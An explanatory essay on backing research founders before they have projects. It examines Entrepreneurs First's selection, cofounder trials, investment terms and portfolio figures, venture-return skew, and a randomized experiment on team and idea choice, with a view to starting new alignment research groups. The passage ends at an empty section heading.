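# Backing research founders: talent investors, focused research organizations and their fit for AI alignment

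## What it means to back a person before a project

Most money for research and new companies goes to people who already have a plan. A scientist sends a funder a proposal, or founders offer investors shares in a company that already exists. A smaller group of programs first looks for people who might found something, then pays them to start and helps them find whatever they still lack, which can include a cofounder, an idea and an organization to work in.

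Entrepreneurs First pays individuals while they look for a cofounder and an idea for a company. Convergent Research finds leaders for focused research organizations (FROs). These are time-limited nonprofits, run like startups, and each builds one tool, dataset or capability that a research field lacks. Brains and Big if True Science train people to design coordinated research programs, in which one person funds and steers projects at several institutions toward a single technical goal. Activate and Cyclotron Road support scientists who are turning laboratory work into a venture. At Flagship Pioneering, which creates biotechnology companies, staff by contrast work out the idea first, and the firm puts a leader in charge later.

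These approaches all developed outside AI safety, but funders of alignment research have reason to study them. Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. A group doing this work needs a research lead, someone who can set a research agenda and direct others in carrying it out. Existing groups can supervise only so many newcomers, so a funder who wants more work done, or wants to try an approach those groups have passed over, soon needs new groups and has to find leads for them among people who have not yet led anything.

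### Paying for a plan, a company or a person

An ordinary research grant pays for a project described in a proposal. The applicant usually already has a university post and a laboratory. Reviewers score the proposal, and the funder looks at the results before renewing the grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as having short review cycles, deliverables defined in advance and renewal policies that punish failure.

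A venture capital firm instead buys part of a company and profits if the company later sells for more. The industry is small. In 2010, the United States had 462 active firms, and only 1,001 companies received venture money for the first time (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*).

Some funding in established science has long gone to people rather than projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) employs biomedical scientists for seven-year terms, renewable after a review, and pays their salaries and research budgets while they stay at their home universities. Harvard Medical School puts the support at roughly $11 million per scientist per term. HHMI leaves the choice of project open, but little else about its investigators is uncertain, because they are established researchers with laboratories, staff and a long list of papers for the selectors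 to read.

In 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for independent research organizations with full-time staff. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) interviews the two officials responsible, and one of them, Adam Russell, describes the idea as betting on teams rather than projects. Each lab first gets about nine months to work out its form and make some technical progress. The NSF still picks the topics, five so far.

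A funder who backs a person before a project lacks most of what funders normally judge, such as a proposal or a product. Entrepreneurs First's *What Is Talent Investing?* (2023) argues that venture capitalists have a fairly reliable list of markers for promising startups, but concedes that people who invest in individuals have no such list and that the failure rate remains extremely high. The funder also takes on work that a grant committee does not do, such as introducing possible cofounders and deciding, some months in, whether anything worth funding has appeared.

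### The order of commitment

A new venture needs a person to lead it, a team, an idea, and an organization that can hold money and employ people. Programs differ in which of these exist when they first provide funding, who supplies the rest, and who can stop the venture afterwards. This order of commitment is a better guide to a program than its name. Cohen and Hochberg (2014) complain in *Accelerating Startups* that some programs with "accelerator" in their names are really incubators.

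| Form of support | In place at the start | Who supplies the rest | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Person, team, idea, host institution | Nothing is missing | The funder, at renewal |
| Incubator | A young company | The founders | The founders, or a market they meet later |
| Accelerator | Founders, an idea, usually a company | The founders, with mentors | Investors, once the program ends |
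| Talent investor | A person | That person, with cofounders from the same program | The talent investor, by declining to fund the team |
| Venture studio | An idea and the studio's own staff | The studio, which recruits a founder | The studio, often before any founder arrives |
| Scientist-entrepreneur fellowship | A person and laboratory work | The fellow, with training and often a host laboratory | Later funders, when the fellowship runs out |
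| FRO | A technical goal and a founding team | The team, often with a parent organization | Its funders, through milestones and a fixed term |

An incubator mostly provides space. Its tenants pay reduced rent for an office and some administrative help, stay for one to five years, and get advice as needed. Cohen and Hochberg describe the purpose as sheltering companies from market forces while they grow. Accelerators try to speed up a company's contact with the market. An accelerator takes a cohort, a group that starts and finishes together, through about three months of seminars and mentoring, ending with a demo day when the founders pitch to investors. Y Combinator, which Paul Graham founded in 2005, was the first. The definition in *Innovation Accelerators* (2019), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, also includes a seed investment in promising companies in exchange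 for shares. So an accelerator already has a company to judge when it chooses. In the 2012 figures that Cohen and Hochberg report, accelerators took 6% of each company on average, in return for the program and a stipend of about $23,000.

A talent investor funds people before they have a company. Entrepreneurs First, for example, assesses every applicant as an individual and gives those it admits a grant for living costs, taking no shares in return. It invests a larger sum, up to $250,000 in exchange for equity, only in teams that its investment committee approves after they have formed.

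Venture studios, by contrast, develop and test ideas themselves before recruiting someone to run the company, Coelsch-Foisner and three colleagues found in a study of 16 studios. That person has to come to care about someone else's idea. According to Esbri's *First the idea—then the founder*, a summary of the study, some studios involve candidates early for this reason, and others rely on shares and a gradual handover.

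Fellowships and FROs sit between these two. A scientist-entrepreneur fellow typically comes with a technology from a laboratory but without a company. An FRO needs a goal concrete enough to describe as a product. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Adam Marblestone, who leads Convergent Research, advises would-be founders to state exactly what they will build. He is much less specific about people. He says the founding team should cover science, engineering and management, but its members shouldn't presume too much about who will end up in which role.

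### Why investors can afford to be wrong

In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google. By 2005 the stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times what it cost. That return would pay for 319 other investments of the same size that returned nothing.

Google is an extreme case of a general pattern in which a few startups produce much of the return. Kerr and colleagues studied all the US startups that received a first round of early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and that 6% produced about half of the gross returns. They had to estimate many of the final values, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Chen reports in *Why startups are hard* that excellent funds lose money about as often as good ones and differ in the size of their winners. An investor can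 lose no more than the stake on a failure, while the gain on a success has no such limit, so turning down the next Google is a far more expensive mistake than backing a startup that fails.

This mistake is also hard to avoid. One large and successful venture firm gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company at the time of the first investment. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Such a weak correlation counts against Entrepreneurs First's claim that the industry has reliable markers. However, the figure covers only companies the firm had already agreed to fund, so it doesn't show how well the partners tell good companies from hopeless ones among all those they consider.

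Investors who cannot tell which projects will succeed can still pay to test one before funding it. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, less than its cost, so nobody should fund it. Suppose, though, that a test gives a good result one time in ten, and that the chance of success is then 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after its cost. Because a good result comes only a tenth of the time, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89. The test doesn't change the project's overall odds of success, but it lets the investor stop before spending the $110 if the result is bad.

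A talent investor's living-cost grant pays for a few months in which to test whether someone can find a cofounder and a plausible idea. This approach depends on the test being cheap and informative, and in some fields it is neither. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that venture investors have moved toward giving a larger number of startups a little money and limited oversight, and are quicker to abandon them. This shift has favored ideas that reveal their prospects quickly over complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less. Much serious research is closer to those complex technologies.

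The market test ultimately decides which ventures survive. Those that can't win over paying customers, or investors who expect a return, close. Investors usually judge a venture before customers do. Kerr and colleagues point out that a handful of investors often decide whether a startup continues well before it has anything to sell, and that their incentives and contacts influence the decision. Investors also make mistakes, as when Bessemer Venture Partners passed on Google and Union Square Ventures passed on Airbnb. But both companies could ask other investors for money, and customers later showed that the rejections were wrong.

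A nonprofit research group may never face either kind of judge, and people who fund alignment research disagree about whether anything can replace them. A philanthropist can decide that one great success is worth many failures, but that success brings in no money for the next round, and there is no price by which to tell which project succeeded.

### Choosing well or helping well

Suppose a program receives 1,000 applications and admits 40 people. Five years later, 20 of the 40 (50%) have raised money for a venture, compared with 96 of the 960 it turned away (10%). These figures make the program look very successful.

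But perhaps the interviewers were very good at picking people, and 18 of the 40 would have raised money without any help. In that case the program caused only two ventures, and most of its apparent success is a selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from choosing strong people. The interviewers may instead have done no better than a lottery. If only four of the 40 would have managed alone, the program caused 16 ventures and the whole gap is a treatment effect. The 50% in the brochure is the same in both cases, so a funder who wants to copy the program can't tell from it whether to copy the interviews or the training.

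Telling these apart takes a comparison group of similarly promising people who did not take part, and a few studies of startup programs have found one. For HHMI, Azoulay and colleagues weighted a group of NIH-funded scientists to resemble the HHMI investigators in past accomplishment, then compared how the two groups' work changed over time. The investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in more novel directions. Advocates of funding people rather than projects often cite this result. A blogger at Nintil wonders whether an effect that large is too good to be true, and whether the model could extend beyond a narrow elite. Weighting can also balance only what researchers can measure, and HHMI's selectors may have noticed something else. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper does not conclude that the NIH should turn itself into HHMI.

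Programs more often report follow-on funding, the money their alumni later raise from others. It arrives early and is easy to count. Among the US accelerators in Cohen and Hochberg, the share of graduates that raised $350,000 or more within a year ranged from 5% to 78%. Better teaching or better applicants could explain that spread, and some of it may be due to salesmanship. An accelerator gathers investors for demo day and vouches for startups that it partly owns. Cohen and Hochberg, citing earlier work, note that this gives it a reason to withhold bad news.

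A success rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. In *Venture Studios in Africa* (2026), a study by the Dutch development bank FMO and two partners, half of studio-built companies raised follow-on funding, compared with a third of companies from accelerators and a fifth from incubators. FMO credits the studios' intensive support. But the studios also report dropping about 80% of their ideas before a company is up and running, and the funding rate excludes those ideas. Of 100 ideas, about 20 become operating companies and perhaps ten of those raise follow-on funding. Accelerators also screen their applicants, but at a different stage and from a different pool, so we can't tell from the two rates which kind of support works better.

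Because returns are so skewed, one company can also account for most of a program's portfolio value, the combined price of all the companies the program has backed. Imagine a program with 100 companies worth $5 million each and one worth $5 billion. That one company makes up 91% of the $5.5 billion portfolio value, which would still be $5 billion if the other 100 had all failed. One company is too little evidence to show whether the program chose its founders well, trained them well or got lucky. A nonprofit that gives its results away has no price to add to the total, and follow-on funding for it means only that another grant-maker has agreed to pay.

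## Entrepreneurs First: investing in individuals before they have an idea

Matt Clifford was 25 and had been a consultant at McKinsey when he cofounded Entrepreneur First (now Entrepreneurs First) in London in 2011, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. His cofounder, Alice Bentinck, had also worked in consulting. The firm began from the idea that many people who could build large companies never try. Clifford gave two reasons for this in *How to be a Founder*, a podcast interview with LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, about the 2022 book of the same name by Clifford and Bentinck. Outside Silicon Valley, starting a company isn't an obvious career for a talented graduate, and someone who does want to start one may not know anybody suitable to do it with. Hoffman is not a neutral interviewer, since he is a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which has backed Entrepreneurs First since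 2017, and he wrote the book's foreword.

When Clifford and Bentinck were starting out, some of the people they consulted told them to recruit business school graduates and put the engineers in a back room. They instead recruited people with technical skills and tried to turn them into business people. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford adds that he and Bentinck didn't know of the Silicon Valley rule against starting a company with a stranger, which is what they were asking people to do.

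The early program served recent graduates. In Fortune's *A tech accelerator grows in London* (2014), Clifford talks about giving 22-year-olds access to senior mentors, and the program included visits to Downing Street and Buckingham Palace. The firm began investing in 2015 and opened in Singapore in 2017, Berlin in 2018, Paris and Bangalore in 2019 and Toronto in 2020, according to Sifted, which covers European startups. By 2022 it had 120 staff and was producing about 120 companies a year. Bentinck told Hoffman that the founders had never changed their belief about missing entrepreneurs, but that they changed their view of how to fix the problem about every two years. She said she now thinks their first attempt was wrong.

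### What the firm looks for in a person

Entrepreneurs First approaches many of its participants itself. It has full-time scouts at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and other US universities, and recruits at top schools in Europe and India. Dylan Castillo, a participant in Berlin in 2022, heard from one of its recruiters on LinkedIn. He filled in a form, mostly about his reasons for applying, and had an interview with the recruiter and the head of the Berlin program (Castillo, 2023, *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*). Others in his cohort had one to three interviews.

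Clifford said the firm received around 20,000 applications a year in 2022. It was then running two cohorts a year in each of six cities, with about 50 people per cohort, so it had roughly 600 places a year and admitted about 3% of applicants.

Clifford set out the selection criteria in Clearer Thinking's *How can you tell if you're cut out for entrepreneurship?* (2023). The firm wants people who are very good at solving problems, unusually determined, and exceptional at a particular skill. It also looks for a record of challenging the status quo, meaning that the applicant has achieved things outside a structured environment without being asked. The last criterion is "followership", the ability to attract other people to one's work. Most applicants are too young to have led anything large, so the firm looks for occasions when talented, senior or very busy people chose to pay attention to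 them. It gives less weight to formal positions such as captain of a sports team.

The exceptional skill is part of what the firm calls "edge", a personal competitive advantage. Entrepreneurs First has no market or profit margins to examine, so it asks what in a person's background might support a believable story, six months later, about building a large company. That could be deep knowledge of a technology, or enough time in an industry to have noticed a problem in it.

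Bentinck traces the idea to around 2014, when many participants wanted to build dating apps. They included machine learning engineers, senior lawyers and someone who had interned at a construction company, and all of them were ignoring what they already knew in favor of what was fashionable. The advantage doesn't have to be large. Bentinck thinks it was enough that the founder of Cleo, a money management app for young people, had worked for about a year and a half at a fast-growing financial technology startup and was himself not long out of university.

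A participant's expertise can also be very thin. Hugo Gibson joined a London cohort in 2016 and left early the next year. His *Discount entrepreneurship and the start-up accelerator* describes a workshop at which participants ranked their technical, industry and general abilities. He thought of himself as a generalist, but a program leader told him he couldn't choose that. After a couple of hours he settled on expertise in internet-connected devices, based on six months at a seismology company in Panama. This was enough to attract a cofounder with a PhD in fluid mechanics.

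Clifford admits that the criteria are "quite boring", and most of them would suit an executive or a consultant equally well. He thinks founders differ from these people mainly in their ability to make things happen with few resources and little clarity about what to do. He calls the criteria reasonably well evidenced after a decade of use but gives no figures. The firm would also find them hard to check, because it mostly sees what happens to the people it admits.

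Clifford cites two academic papers, one on the US and one on China, to support the broader claim that more people could be founders. Both look at recessions, when banks hire fewer graduates. By his account, more would-be bankers start companies in those years, and their companies do better on average than those started in normal years. This suggests that talented people can be good founders without a lifelong urge to start a company. It doesn't show that an interviewer can identify them, and Clifford himself says that the median person is better off with a job.

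Entrepreneurs First is fairly open about its mistakes. It says that its staff, whom it calls talent investors, sometimes choose someone exceptional who turns out not to be suited to founding a company, and that even a suitable person may well fail with a first startup. Clifford told McKinsey that the firm has also "messed up" whenever it tried to predict the future itself, and that it doesn't need its own ideas because the people it picks supply them. He also thinks that no interview can reveal certain qualities, which is the main reason for the next stage of the process.

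### Twelve weeks of trying cofounders

The program has two 12-week parts, Form and Launch. In Form, participants look for a cofounder and an idea. In London, Entrepreneurs First gives participants a £6,000 grant for living costs, which they can also spend on their company. In Berlin in 2022, the equivalent was €2,000 a month for three months.

A cohort begins with a weekend away. Participants then talk to one another about possible businesses, which Castillo compares to speed dating, until two of them find something they both want to work on. The pair then talks to potential customers to learn whether the problem they have in mind is real. Castillo spoke to more than 100 potential customers over the three months. Teams see their advisers every week. In Castillo's cohort, they also pitched to the other teams every second Friday.

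The firm wants people to search for a cofounder and an idea at the same time. Bentinck argues that the best ideas come from asking what two particular people could build together, and that someone who recruits help for an existing idea will miss them. Clifford adds that strangers in a cohort can find out in a week or two whether they work well together, while friends may avoid finding out because breaking up would be awkward. Entrepreneurs First's *How we add value* encourages people to form and re-form teams quickly during the first eight weeks. These are Bentinck and Clifford's beliefs about how good teams form, and experiments on matching strangers test them more directly than the stories of successful alumni can.

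Gibson's first partnership went badly. He and his cofounder wanted to work on energy, but together they knew roughly five people in the industry. They moved from smart plugs for fridges to forecasting solar power, then to energy trading, then back to fridges, without building anything. When they gave up, a program leader reviewed with them what they had learned and invited Gibson to a Monday meeting for people without a cofounder. He soon found another partner, a security expert who had worked at Google, and they won a first investment. Gibson then quit because he realized he didn't care enough about the security of connected devices to spend years on it.

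Entrepreneurs First says that around 80% of participants find a cofounder and settle on an idea within eight weeks. In Castillo's account of the Berlin cohort, roughly 50 people formed 49 teams over three months, so the average participant joined about two, and Castillo tried three. Anyone without a team after eight weeks had to leave, though they kept the full stipend. By the end, about half the participants had no team, and 13 teams pitched for investment. Both accounts may be accurate, since a team formed by week eight can break up by week twelve. Berlin was also only one cohort, and perhaps a weak one.

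At the end of Form, the remaining teams go before an investment committee. Castillo's team submitted a video, a slide deck and a product demonstration, and the committee also considered the opinions of the team's advisers and the local staff before turning the team down. Castillo writes that he would still do the program again because of the people he met and because it forced him to talk to customers.

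### Choosing people, then choosing teams

Entrepreneurs First therefore selects twice. It admits individuals based on a form and a few conversations, and three months later it decides which teams to invest in. The admission decision can be rough because it commits the firm to little. In Berlin, stipends for 50 people came to about €300,000, or about €23,000 for each of the 13 teams that reached the committee. Staff, offices and recruiting add to that, but the firm could watch 50 people at work for roughly the price of two or three investments.

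In return, the firm learns things it would have missed in an interview. Clifford says it knows far more about a person after three months, and that participants also learn a lot about themselves. Some decide they don't want to be founders. Castillo was surprised by how many dropped out in Berlin, and came to see the program as a low-risk way for people to find out whether they want to be founders.

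Most of the selection in Berlin happened before the committee met. Participants rejected one another as cofounders, or left, and about half were gone by the time anyone pitched. The firm was relying on the judgment of participants who had worked together and were about to commit several years to their choice of cofounder. They may have had better information than any interviewer has. But someone could also miss out because nobody in a group of 50 happened to suit them.

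The test's quality depends on how people behave while the firm is watching. Staff graded the weekly check-ins in Berlin, and Castillo says teams therefore treated them as pitches and avoided difficult questions. He felt that the program had become a kind of game, with levels such as 20 customer interviews a week, and that he had often played it instead of making something people wanted. Gibson noticed something similar when he watched the previous cohort pitch to investors, as all 21 teams seemed to him to have the same gestures and tone of voice.

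Even so, the test suits the businesses that Entrepreneurs First mostly backs. Clifford says few of its companies have failed through poor execution. They usually fail early because customers don't want what they offer, and a team can learn a lot about that in three months of calling potential customers. A team would learn much less in three months about an idea whose value depends on years of laboratory work.

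### What the money buys

The terms have changed several times. In 2016 the firm provided £17,000 and took 8% of the resulting company, according to Business Insider's *Startup creator Entrepreneur First has raised a £40 million fund*. Gibson's cohort, which began that autumn, faced two committees. Teams got £10,000 if they passed the first, at three months, and £70,000 if they passed the second, at six months. The £70,000 was a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares. By January 2023 there was one committee, at three months, and the investment was £80,000.

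The current offer dates from May 2024, when Bentinck (2024) announced in *Updating our global pre-seed investment offer to up to $250k* that every company approved by the committee would get $125,000 for 8% of its shares, with the option of another $125,000. Founders can take the second $125,000 only if they register the company in Delaware and move to San Francisco for Launch. Transpose Platform, a partner investor, helps provide this optional money.

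Both halves usually take the form of a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares when the company first sells shares at an agreed price, so nobody has to decide yet what a three-month-old company is worth. The SAFE for 8% fixes the firm's share of the company until that first sale, however many other SAFEs the founders sign. The optional SAFE has no fixed percentage, and its holder pays the same price as the new investors. If the founders have given someone else a better deal on another SAFE, a "most favored nation" clause gives the holder that deal too.

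Suppose a company takes both halves and then raises $2 million from outsiders on a SAFE with a $20 million valuation cap. The outsiders are due 10%. Entrepreneurs First is due its 8%, plus about 0.6% from the optional $125,000, which converts at the same cap. The founders and staff have the remaining 81%. If new investors then buy a fifth of the company, everyone else's share shrinks by a fifth, and Entrepreneurs First's 8% becomes 6.4%.

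In this example the same sum buys 8% of the company on one set of terms and 0.6% on the other. The company was riskier when the firm agreed to the 8%, because it had only 12 weeks of history. But much of the difference is in effect the price of the program, including help finding a cofounder. Founders who already have a partner and an idea would be paying for help they don't need.

Launch prepares the company to raise a seed round, its first substantial money from outside investors. Teams work on their product, look for customers and practice pitching, and the program ends with a demo day. Entrepreneurs First says its companies typically raise $1 million to $7 million within a couple of weeks of pitching in San Francisco. It may also invest up to $5 million in their later rounds.

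### How many people end up with a funded company

The firm advertises the number and value of its companies, but not the share of participants who get investment. Sifted reported in 2021 that the firm had been investing in at least 100 startups a year, and Clifford's figure for 2022 was about 120. With two founders each, that makes 200 to 240 people a year out of about 600 admitted, so roughly 33% to 40% of participants reached a funded company.

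A cross-check gives a similar answer, about one in three. The firm describes an alumni network of more than 3,000 founders and usually puts the number of companies created at around 500, which would account for about 1,000 of them. The company count is unreliable, however. Sifted reported over 500 in 2021 and around 500 in 2025, by which time a firm adding 100 a year should have passed 800.

Getting funded is also an early milestone, since the firm itself makes that decision. In 2021 Sifted found that about one in ten of the companies on the firm's website had raised a Series A, the round that usually follows seed funding, or gone further. Many of the companies were young, and all 12 that had reached a later round or a sale dated from 2017 or before, so the proportion probably rose afterwards. But the website may leave out companies that have closed, and the firm doesn't give a figure for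 its failure rate.

These figures also don't show how many of the companies exist because of the program. Clifford says its purpose is to create companies that otherwise wouldn't exist, and some alumni agree. John Flynn, who cofounded the speech company Sonantic and sold it to Spotify, says he would never have met his cofounder without it. That is good evidence that Sonantic depended on the program, but people who were among the 3% of applicants admitted and were ready to quit their jobs might well have founded a different company without it. Nobody has tracked similar applicants whom the firm rejected.

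### What a $16 billion portfolio means

In March 2026 Entrepreneurs First announced that its companies were worth over $16 billion in total, up from $3 billion in 2021. The growth looks rather different when the figures from the years in between are included.

| Date | Reported portfolio value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $450 million | Business Insider |
| 2021 | $3 billion | Entrepreneurs First |
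| 2021 | Over $4 billion | Sifted |
| 2022 | About $10 billion | Hoffman |
| October 2025 | Over $13 billion | Sifted |
| March 2026 | Over $16 billion | Entrepreneurs First |

More than half of the increase since 2021 had happened by 2022, after a boom in startup prices. Clifford told McKinsey that year that some of the "exuberant valuations of 2021" were due for a correction. The total rose by about 60% from 2022 to 2026, while the firm kept adding companies to it.

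A few companies account for much of the value. Sifted listed the ten portfolio companies that had raised the most money by 2021. Tractable, which uses AI to process insurance claims, was worth €909 million, and the other nine were worth between €700 million and €1 billion combined. Tractable made up around half of the top ten's value and perhaps a quarter of the whole portfolio's. In 2016 the firm's best-known success was Magic Pony, an AI company that Twitter had bought for a reported $150 million. If the $450 million total for that year included the sale, Magic Pony made up a third of it. The firm has not broken down the $16 billion by company, though Bentinck names Cleo, Gensyn, Aztec, Comind and PolyAI among the winners.

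Most of the $16 billion also belongs to other people, including the founders and later investors. An 8% stake would be worth about $1.3 billion, and new funding rounds dilute such stakes. Lewin (2026), in *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise*, reports that the firm had not sold any of its positions or begun actively generating returns, although it was working on plans to do so. Acquisitions such as Magic Pony presumably paid it something, but the portfolio value is mostly based on what investors paid for small stakes in companies, and it will take sales or stock market listings to show whether those prices were right.

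Those valuations still help the firm raise money. Gibson complains that investment funds collect a yearly fee on the money they manage as well as a share of any profit, so a firm can make good money by raising larger funds even if its companies disappoint. He goes too far in treating the profit share as worthless, given how much a single successful company can return, but his point about incentives is fair.

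The March 2026 announcement included $200 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.3 billion. The investors included Hoffman, Greylock, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Most of the money, $130 million, was invested in Entrepreneurs First itself, the company that runs the program, and the rest went to the fund that invests in startups. The valuation therefore reflects what experienced investors, several of whom already had a stake, think the firm may earn in future.

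Soon afterwards, in April 2026, Clifford gave up his executive role and became non-executive chair for one day a week, according to de la Maza's *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*. Bentinck remains chief executive. Clifford, who in 2024 ran a cohort called def/acc for founders who want to make powerful AI go well, now leads international affairs at the AI company Anthropic. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder loosely based on the US agency DARPA. He resigned from that post in September after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest with his Anthropic role, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

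### The move to San Francisco

Entrepreneurs First used to run its program in places where it thought founders were missing, but since 2024 it has been bringing founders to San Francisco. Teams form in London or Bangalore and spend Launch in California once the committee has approved them. Another cohort stays in San Francisco throughout. By March 2026, the firm said that all its companies incorporate in the US and that it expects them to build from San Francisco. About 60% of the founders are still European, and Bentinck told Lewin that a similar share move to the US for good.

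Entrepreneurs First has closed most of its other sites. Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US* (2025) reported that the firm was ending its French cohort and moving a two-month residency for recent graduates from Germany to the Bay Area. It had already closed its programs in Singapore, Berlin, Hong Kong and Toronto. The Paris staff stayed on to scout for people across Europe. The French program had not obviously failed. It had invested in 60 startups worth more than $500 million since 2018, according to French Tech Journal's *French Tech Wire*.

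Bentinck's first reason for the move is that American companies try new products faster and have more to spend. She says some startups reach hundreds of thousands of dollars in annual revenue within three months of arriving. Founders in the German residency had been calling American customers in the middle of the European night. She also says that the leading AI labs are drawing the best founders to the Bay Area. Investors are another reason. Companies now raise $2 million to $3 million in three or four days, and the firm says that since the move its companies raise money in half the time and at twice the valuation.

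It's hard to know how much of this to credit to San Francisco. Investors became much more enthusiastic about AI startups over the same period, and most of the firm's companies now work on applied AI or other advanced technology. The firm has also begun asking for applicants who aspire to build a company in the US, so it may be choosing different people. A higher valuation also doesn't always mean a better company. If American investors pay more for the same startup, its founders keep more of their shares and the portfolio's total valuation rises without the company being any better. Revenue would be more convincing evidence, but the firm gives only examples from its stronger companies.

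Tractable, Cleo, PolyAI and Magic Pony all came out of the firm before the move, so a program can evidently produce valuable companies without San Francisco. But London had plenty of investors by then. Clifford remembers perhaps one dedicated seed fund there in 2011. By 2022, hundreds of people or more were coming to the firm's demo days, and the London investor LocalGlobe had invested in 21 of its companies.

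The move shows which parts of the program the firm thinks it can provide anywhere. It still finds people and pairs them up in London and Bangalore, but it could not create, at least not well enough, a crowd of customers and investors there who decide within days. In 2022 Clifford told Hoffman that it made little sense to seek out people in Silicon Valley who had never thought of founding a company, because anyone there who was suited to it would already have thought of it. Yet the firm now has scouts at Stanford and Berkeley. It set out to supply what other places lacked, and has concluded that its companies do best where investors and customers are already plentiful. Anyone copying the first 12 weeks would need to know who will pay for the second 12 and the years after that.

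## Matching cofounders: what experiments on team formation show

Aspiring founders often hear that they should start a company with someone they have known or worked with for years. Clifford thinks this makes sense in Silicon Valley, where a founder probably knows several good candidates. In a Greylock podcast, recorded as he and Bentinck looked ahead to 2021, he argued that the advice is risky in places with fewer founders, because the best partner is probably someone the founder hasn't met. Clifford and Bentinck's firm therefore tries to substitute a few weeks of joint work for a long acquaintance.

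The two founders believe this produces good teams and teaches participants what they need in a partner. Researchers have run several experiments on how teams form and perform, but have much less evidence on whether the process improves the participants.

### How a trial partnership works

At the time of the podcast, about 60% of the program's participants had a technical edge. The firm hoped to pair them with "catalysts", restless people who usually knew some engineering and wanted to take a specialist's work to market. Bentinck says a shared technical language makes it easier to build a team. She also says people are often bad at judging who would complement them, which is a reason to try partners out instead of choosing by profile.

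Two participants who are interested in each other as cofounders set an ambitious goal and spend 48 hours working toward it. Clifford's test is whether each makes the other more productive. A pair that does well continues and keeps applying the test. Otherwise they separate, and each tries someone else from a cohort of 50 or 100. Bentinck said that participants tried about two and a half cofounders on average in eight weeks.

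Quick, easy breakups are hard to arrange outside a program. Two people who team up on their own may need a couple of months to find out that they work badly together. By then they have a prototype to argue over and perhaps no other potential cofounder. In a cohort, everyone is looking for a partner at the same time, and people who choose badly may lose only two days.

The method has produced at least some strong teams, such as the founders of Tractable, a machine learning graduate and a computer vision researcher who had never met before they joined the program. It also seems to work online. Bentinck said team building stayed at about 90% of its usual level when the pandemic forced the firm to run its programs remotely.

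Bentinck adds that the firm's teams are more likely to survive than teams that form elsewhere, but she gives no figures. Even if the matching did nothing, careful admissions, the stipend and the later investment could all help a team last longer.

### Choosing teammates, ideas or both

Clifford and Bentinck let participants choose both their cofounder and their idea. In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023) tested these two choices separately on 939 engineering students taking a compulsory entrepreneurship course at a German university. They randomly divided the students into four groups. Students in one group chose both their teammates and their idea, while those in another chose neither. Students in the third group chose their teammates but received one of 15 prepared ideas, and those in the fourth chose their idea but received random teammates.

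The students formed 310 teams, nearly all of three people, and spent 11 weeks turning an idea into a pitch deck. Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the decks without seeing the students' names. Three of them read each deck and rated its novelty, feasibility, market potential and chance of success, and how likely they were to invite the team to a meeting. Each judge also divided an imaginary $1 million among the decks they had read.

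The table gives each group's average score across these measures, in standard deviations above the group that chose neither. The adjusted figures account for differences between semesters, mentors and evaluators, and for the order in which evaluators read the decks.

| What students chose | Simple difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
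| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Choosing an idea helped most. A gain of 0.4 standard deviations would put an average team ahead of roughly two-thirds of the teams that had no choice. Boss and colleagues estimate that evaluators gave an average of about $31,000 to teams that chose only their idea, $20,000 to teams that chose both their idea and their teammates, and $14,000 to teams that chose neither. The overall scores of teams that chose both weren't reliably better than those of teams that chose neither. So among students who could pick their idea, those with random teammates did better than those who also picked their teammates.

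Choosing only an idea has a clear advantage in both columns. The benefit of choosing only teammates is much less certain. It depends heavily on the adjustments, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard in the researchers' more cautious analysis.

Outside raters compared 15 of the students' own ideas with 15 of the prepared ones and found no significant difference in quality, so better ideas may not explain the gain. A better fit between the idea and the team's interests explained only about 13% of it. The researchers think that people may also work harder on something they have chosen.

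It's less clear why adding a choice of teammates made things worse. Students tended to pick people they already knew, and their teams were less varied in gender and field of study, but the lack of variety didn't account for the drop. The researchers suspect overconfidence. Teams that chose both their teammates and their idea rated their own chance of success about 14 percentage points higher than teams that chose neither, but evaluators saw no reliable difference between them. Students who were happy with their friends and their idea may have stopped looking for problems. This explanation fits the data but remains a guess, because the experiment didn't vary confidence separately.

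These results are a warning for Clifford and Bentinck, though not a direct test of their method. The students took an average of 13 minutes to form a team, then worked with it for the rest of the course, with no trial period or planned chance to find someone else. Frequent breakups might prevent the complacency that Boss and colleagues describe, particularly if most participants start as strangers. The experiment compared teams that students chose with random teams, so it can't show how well an experienced matchmaker would do. A pitch deck is also an early and unreliable sign of whether a business will succeed.

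Choosing teammates mostly prevented below-average results, while choosing an idea raised scores across most of the range, including well above the middle. An investor who depends on a few very successful companies should care more about the upper end, so the freedom to choose an idea is probably more worth protecting.

### What a team gains from its neighbors

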